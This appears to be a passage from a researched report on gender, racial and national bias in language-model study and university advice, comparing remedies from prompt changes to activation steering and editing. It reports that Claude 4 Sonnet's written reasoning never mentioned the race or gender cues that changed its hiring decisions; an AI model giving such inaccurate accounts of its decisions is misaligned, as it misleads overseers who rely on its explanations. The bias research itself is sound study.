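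The boundary is less clear inside schools and universities. A school that uses a model to assess whether a pupil belongs on an academic or a vocational track is probably covered, even if it calls the assessment a recommendation. A university chatbot that tells applicants they are unlikely to qualify is harder to classify, because it doesn't decide admissions but may stop someone from applying.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

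## Which remedies reduce the bias, and by how much?

Several remedies greatly reduce the measured bias, but researchers tested the most effective ones on hiring, prices or general chat, so it isn't clear how well they would work for course advice. Remedies tested directly on course and university recommendations had modest or mixed effects. Students can use some of the remedies themselves, people who build applications on models can use others, and some are available mainly to the developers who train models.

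| Remedy | Who can apply it | What researchers tested it on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for regional universities | Student | University advice | Helped some countries, removed others |
| Leaving out the name | Student or application builder | Course advice | Gender differences 24% to 39% smaller |
| Telling the model to ignore identity | Application builder | Mainly hiring | Worked in simple tests, failed in realistic ones |
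| Collecting concrete facts | Application builder | Ratings by simulated counsellors | Average difference fell from 0.19 to 0.07 |
| Supplying a relevant number | Application builder | Prices, salaries and forecasts | Differences mostly disappeared |
| Higher temperature | Application builder | Course advice | STEM difference 26% smaller, others under 10% |
| Full catalogue and re-ranking | Application builder | Not tested in the studies discussed here | Unknown |
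| Post-training | Developer | Ordinary chats, including career advice | Stereotypes 3 to 12 times smaller |
| Steering with a probe | Developer | Chats about food, hobbies and character | Worked only when users had stated their identity |
| Editing out group differences | Developer | Hiring | Gaps below 2.5 percentage points |

### Asking for universities nearby

*Where Should I Study?* tested whether a student could counter the models' preference for the United States and Britain by asking for closer universities. It added a sentence to its basic prompt asking for universities "regionally accessible from my location". The table shows the average scores before and after.

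| Model | Accessibility, basic prompt | Accessibility, regional prompt | Reputation, basic prompt | Reputation, regional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Reputation fell by a third to a half, while accessibility barely changed in two of the models. Gemma's average accessibility score was 0.15. A university in the student's own country scores 1, so at most 15% of Gemma's suggestions were there, though the true share could be higher if the researchers scored universities they couldn't identify as zero. Mistral's suggestions were slightly less accessible than before, even though the student had asked for more accessible ones.

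The effect on individual countries was erratic. Nigeria's geographic score rose in all three models, to between 0.34 and 0.38, and Ghana's rose too. But South Africa's fell from at least 0.84 to zero in all three, and the Philippines and Germany each fell to zero in both models that had previously covered it. India and Brazil had scored zero with the basic prompt and stayed there. A zero can mean that a model named no universities in a country or only the lowest-ranked one, so a fall to zero doesn't always mean that the country vanished from the lists.

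The results were probably poor partly because the prompt gave the student's nationality but not their location. A Nigerian student might live in Lagos or in London. Naming a city might work better, though the researchers didn't test this.

The fall in reputation isn't necessarily a failure either. Universities outside the QS ranking score zero for reputation, and many nearby universities are unranked. A student who has to live at home may prefer an unranked university an hour away to a famous one on another continent. The demographic score fell in all three models because it weights reputation and accessibility equally, whereas such a student would give accessibility more weight.

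Students can also say more about their interests, but in the same study, women who stressed a strong engineering background still got many social-policy suggestions. Asking for fifteen courses instead of five might help more, because a course that bias has pushed from fifth place to sixth would still appear. This is only a guess based on how ranked lists work.

### Hiding the name and other cues

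An application can delete a student's name before the message reaches the model. In an audit by Benedetto and colleagues, this reduced the difference between men's and women's lists by 24% to 39%, depending on the measure. Most of the difference remained because Italian word endings still revealed the student's gender.

An Italian application could therefore rewrite the whole message. For example, it could shorten "Sono una studentessa e devo scegliere un corso di laurea" ("I am a student and I have to choose a degree") to "Devo scegliere un corso di laurea", which removes both gendered words, *una* and *studentessa*. If the application did this for everyone, the model would receive the same text from men and women whose messages differed only in gendered words, so their lists would differ only by chance. But everyone would then get the baseline list, which looks much like the one men get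 now. Women would see more engineering and less social science, and men would still see a narrow range of subjects.

Rewriting is harder when a detail reveals the student's group and is also useful. Karvonen and Marks tested this by adding membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymised CVs. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, even though the prompt told them not to discriminate. A college name also indicates prestige and location, but a later edit aimed specifically at race reduced the gap, so race probably explains part of it.

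Deleting the college would have hidden a real qualification, and deleting a student's nationality would prevent the model from giving correct advice about fees and visas. Deleting names does less harm. Salinas and colleagues point out that a chatbot may serve customers better if it knows their names, but an application can withhold the name from the model and insert it into the greeting afterwards.

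### Telling the model to ignore identity

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it works well in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks tried four versions in hiring prompts: a short reminder of discrimination law, a longer warning about the legal consequences, an instruction to the model to check its hidden assumptions, and a detailed set of principles for fair hiring. When the prompt contained little besides the CV, racial and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

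The instructions stopped working when the prompt looked more like one a company would write. Adding a description of Meta's location and culture to the same instructions raised Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

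Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap. It came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although the researchers ran that test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Karvonen and Marks also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. A university that tells its chatbot to ignore gender therefore can't use the chatbot's explanations to confirm that it does.

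OpenAI's study of ChatGPT contains a less direct test. ChatGPT could receive a user's name from its memory of earlier chats or from "custom instructions", a profile the user fills in. OpenAI introduced this profile with a warning that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests and an instruction to use it only when it bore directly on the question. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's rates of harmful stereotypes were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from the profile. The warning may explain this, but the two features also presented the name in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the warning's effect.

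The closest evidence on study advice is from the test by Hossain and colleagues, where the career plans showed no gender gap, but the test combined such an instruction with full biographies. The hiring results suggest that a university should test its instruction with the chatbot's complete prompt, including any text about the university, because a short test prompt could make the instruction look more effective than it is.

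### Giving the model facts and numbers

An application can ask for a student's grades, favourite subjects and budget before recommending anything. Adamczyk and colleagues ran simulated counselling sessions in which concrete metrics cut the average difference from 0.19 to 0.07, though the models were rating students rather than suggesting subjects.

Experiments by Salinas and colleagues help show which added facts reduce bias. The researchers gave GPT-4 three levels of detail about each request. For a bicycle, one prompt gave only the seller's name, a second added the make, model and year, and a third also included a published value of $500. Adding the description narrowed the gaps between the offers suggested for different names but often left a significant difference. Adding the published value made the offers almost identical.

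For a house, GPT-4's offers differed little by race when the prompt gave only a name, but a racial gap appeared when the prompt also described the house's size and location. The description gave GPT-4 a new basis for stereotyping, and in some answers it explicitly assumed that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. Adding an estimated price of $500,000 removed the gap.

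A number of this kind is a *numerical anchor*, a figure from which the model can work out most of its answer. In the chess prompts, one player had a rating of 1,800 and the other 1,600. The standard rating formula gives the stronger player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76

and this leaves little for a name to influence. Anchors removed the differences in most of the scenarios, which also included elections, sport and salaries.

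Fees, entry requirements and the share of applicants with similar grades who got in could serve as anchors for university advice. They might stop a model from guessing that a poorer student has weaker grades or no chance of a scholarship, but none of the studies discussed here tested this. The choice of subject has no comparable anchor, because no published figure measures how much a particular student would enjoy chemistry.

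An anchor can also carry an existing bias into the answer. Salinas and colleagues used previous salary as the anchor for a job offer, and gave every candidate the same figure. In practice, a woman whose last employer underpaid her would supply a lower figure, and the model would make her the same offer as a man with that salary. A biased teacher's predicted grade would cause the same problem for a student.

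### Raising the temperature

An application builder can usually set the model's temperature. Dividing the model's raw scores by a higher temperature brings the probabilities of different words closer together. If the odds of naming engineering instead of nursing are *o* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* they are

o^(1/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model's odds of naming engineering are 3 to 2 for a man and 2 to 3 for a woman. At a temperature of zero, it always names engineering for the man and never for the woman. At 0.3, it names engineering 79% of the time for the man and 21% for the woman, a gap of 59 points. At 0.6, the figures are 66% and 34%, a gap of 33 points.

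Raising the temperature can also widen a gap. If the model recommends engineering to the two students with probabilities of 80% and 60% at a temperature of 1, it always recommends engineering to both at zero, so there is no gap. At 0.6 the probabilities are 91% and 66%, a gap of 25 points.

Benedetto and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on the Italian course lists. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 reduced the distances between groups on the STEM score by an average of 0.19, or 26%. The distances on the two axes that describe which disciplines the models recommended fell by less than 10%. They conclude that the effect is too weak and inconsistent to rely on. Higher temperatures also made the format of the replies less regular, so it is harder for an application to extract the courses automatically.

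Even the 26% may overstate the benefit. Repetitions at a temperature of zero are nearly identical, so each group's scores come from very few distinct lists, and chance can push the groups further apart. At 0.6 the repetitions vary more, and some of the apparent improvement may come only from smaller chance differences between the groups.

### Searching a full catalogue

With *retrieval*, a program searches a catalogue and puts the matching entries into the prompt, and the model chooses among them instead of relying on the courses it remembers. This could help with universities that models rarely name. *Where Should I Study?* found that Llama named one of 46 ranked Indian universities. An application with all 46 in its catalogue could suggest the others to a student whose grades and subject fit.

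Searching with the student's whole message can introduce bias, because the word *studentessa* or the name of a club can influence which courses the program finds. The builder can avoid this by having the student fill in a form and searching only on subject, grades, budget and region. Two students with the same answers would then get the same list of courses. The model could still favour different courses for each student, unless ordinary code does the ranking and the model only explains the result.

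*Re-ranking* changes the order of the candidates to meet another goal, such as variety. For example, a program might give each course a match score and add 0.10 if the list has nothing from that course's sector yet.

| Course | Match score | Sector |
|---|---|---|
| Computer engineering | 0.90 | Engineering |
| Electronic engineering | 0.88 | Engineering |
| Mechanical engineering | 0.85 | Engineering |
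| Economics | 0.80 | Economics |
| Nursing | 0.70 | Medicine |

Ranking by match alone gives a list of three engineering courses. With the bonus, computer engineering still comes first, economics is second at 0.90, and electronic engineering is third at 0.88, ahead of nursing at 0.80. A man with these scores would see a wider range of subjects, but he would no longer see mechanical engineering, which matched him better than economics did.

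Re-ranking does not correct biased match scores. If the program underestimated every woman's fit with engineering by 0.15, the bonus would add variety to each woman's list but would not raise engineering to where it would rank for a man with the same interests. A catalogue also has gaps. One built from the QS ranking would leave out most of the world's colleges, including many that poorer students could afford.

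### What later training changed at OpenAI

Developers can reduce bias during post-training, before anyone builds an application. Eloundou and colleagues measured this in four OpenAI models by comparing each finished model with an earlier version that had learned to follow instructions from examples but had not gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison covered 18 tasks and a random sample of chats, all with stored names that suggested a man or a woman.

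Harmful gender stereotypes were 3 to 12 times less common in the finished models than in their earlier versions. A line fitted through all the results put the finished models' rate at about a fifth of the earlier rate. For example, if the share of answers that fitted a stereotype had exceeded the share that reversed it by 2 percentage points, the gap would typically fall to about 0.4 points. This is the largest improvement that any study discussed here measured on real requests.

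The tasks included career advice, but the two education tasks were solving mathematics problems and writing recommendation letters, so the comparison doesn't establish how much training reduced bias in degree recommendations. Reinforcement learning may also not account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI could have applied other measures at the same stage.

The commercial models in the Italian audit had all gone through post-training, but their course recommendations still changed with gendered word endings, which suggests that post-training reduces the bias only to a limited extent.

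### Steering the model's picture of the student

A developer can also intervene while the model is running. At each of its layers, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Neplenbroek and colleagues had trained linear probes to read a user's group from these numbers, and they then used the same probes to change them. The method has four steps:

1. Collect introductions in which users state their group or give no information about it.
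2. After each introduction, add the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or race, age or class) and record the activations.
3. Train the probe to predict the correct answer. It learns a set of weights for each group, including one for "no information".
4. During a new conversation, multiply the weights for the desired group by a strength *N* and add them to the activations.

If *h* stands for the activations and *w* for the weights of the desired group, the last step is

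h′ = h + N × w

Suppose there are only two activations, 3 and 4, and the weights for "man" are 0.1 and −0.2. The probe's score for "man" is 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.5. With a strength of 20, the activations become 5 and 0, and the score rises to 0.5. A real model has thousands of activations, and the researchers used a strength of 200 for Gemma.

Steering worked well for users who had stated their group and then discussed interests associated with another. When men discussed stereotypically female interests, Gemma ranked "man" as the most likely gender in 51% of conversations without steering and 100% with steering. The paper reports that, with steering, the stated group ranked as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, but its table for Gemma includes combinations as low as 69%.

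Steering did much less for users who had not stated their group, which is the more common concern in study advice. The researchers steered these conversations towards "no information", but the models often mentioned the stereotyped group more than before. After conversations about stereotypically Black interests, the share of OLMo's answers that mentioned only Black people rose from 33% to 44%. Llama's answers about Asian and Hispanic groups moved the same way. Gemma improved on gender, and its mentions of women fell from 40% to 35% after conversations about stereotypically female interests.

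Too much steering also damages the writing. Gemma wrote normally at a steering strength of 200 when asked for a story about a male user's favourite hobby. At 500 it called an armchair his "working son", and at the highest strength it repeated a phrase about a successful son until the answer ended.

None of these conversations were about courses, and representing a student accurately might not make the advice fairer. If steering strengthens Gemma's representation of a student as a woman, Gemma could recommend more of the courses it associates with women. The test measured whether the model retained information about who the user was. That is useful for a student who wants tailored advice, but it is a different aim from treating men and women alike.

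### Editing out the difference between groups

Karvonen and Marks used a related method with the opposite aim of making a model's activations carry the same information about race and gender for everyone. They ran the model on invented decision prompts with known identities and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction that separates them, for example Black from white. They divided each number in this direction by that activation's usual spread, so that highly variable activations would not dominate, and scaled the result to a length of 1.

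If *u* is this direction, *v* the activations and *b* the point halfway between the two groups' averages along *u*, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

The term v·u measures how far the activations lie along the direction. Suppose *u* affects only the first of two activations, and the groups average 6 and 2 on it, so *b* is 4. If a Black candidate's activations are 7 and 5, and a white candidate's are 1 and 5, the edit changes both pairs to 4 and 5. This removes the difference between the candidates along this direction but leaves the second activation, which might concern their experience, unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every word and at every layer.

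The researchers tested the edit on four open models, using the realistic hiring prompts where the instructions had failed. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked when a college affiliation was the only sign of race, although the researchers had found the direction using more direct signals. This is encouraging because Nguyen and Tan's earlier attempt to erase racial information from two small models removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's format changed.

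The side effects were small for most models. On a broad knowledge test, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B. The two Gemma 3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. A cruder version of the edit, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left these two models unable to give valid answers. In prompts where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

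Editing the model's activations has the best results of any remedy in realistic conditions, but those tests all involved hiring. The models answered yes or no, whereas recommending a list of courses involves many choices, and gender may affect them through more than one direction in the activations. The edit also covered only men and women, and Black and white candidates. A university could apply it to an open model that it runs itself. Students and outside developers could not use it on ChatGPT or Claude, because only the companies that make them have access to the activations.

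### Over-correction

A remedy can overcorrect. In the realistic hiring prompts, every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was interacting with the instructions against discrimination, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they removed that language. They left the instructions in, so those may have contributed to the gaps.

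The counselling study by Adamczyk and colleagues shows a seemingly similar pattern. When a student considered for a gifted programme was described in vague negative terms, the models rated an African American boy 0.56 higher than a student with no label, and an Asian girl 0.52 higher. The researchers write that models seemed to "defend" immigrant students and those who were first in their family to attend university against such descriptions. But White students got higher ratings too, so compensation for past discrimination can't be the whole explanation.

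In course advice, over-correction might mean recommending engineering to a woman who has said she wants to be a nurse. An audit that reports only the size of a difference would not distinguish this from the original bias, and one that averages over many requests could miss it because opposite biases cancel out.

### When a lower score isn't fairer advice

A remedy can close the gap between two groups without helping either one. Suppose men's lists have an average STEM score of 9 and women's have 6. A remedy could reduce the difference to zero by raising the women's score to 9, lowering the men's to 6 or giving everyone random courses. Random courses would be useless to both groups. Eloundou and colleagues similarly note that a chatbot that never responds has no name bias.

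Changing the temperature reduced the STEM distance, which Benedetto and colleagues traced to a rise, in every group, in the number of lists consisting almost entirely of STEM courses. Such lists suit a student who wants to be an engineer but give an undecided student less variety. The change still counts as an improvement on this measure.

To detect this, an auditor would need to report each group's scores before and after the remedy, as well as the difference between them. The auditor would also need to measure how well the courses fit students' requests and use at least one other measure of bias. Someone who checked only Nigeria and Ghana would have judged the regional prompt a success.

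Most of these remedies could also remove tailoring that students want. An edit that makes the model represent every student's race the same way might weaken its answer to a Black student who asks for universities with many Black students. Karvonen and Marks did not aim to remove all information about race or gender from the model, but their tests included no requests where identity should have mattered. A developer could check for this problem with two sets of prompts. The list should stay the same when a prompt mentions a demographic cue in passing, and change when the student asks for advice that takes their background into account.
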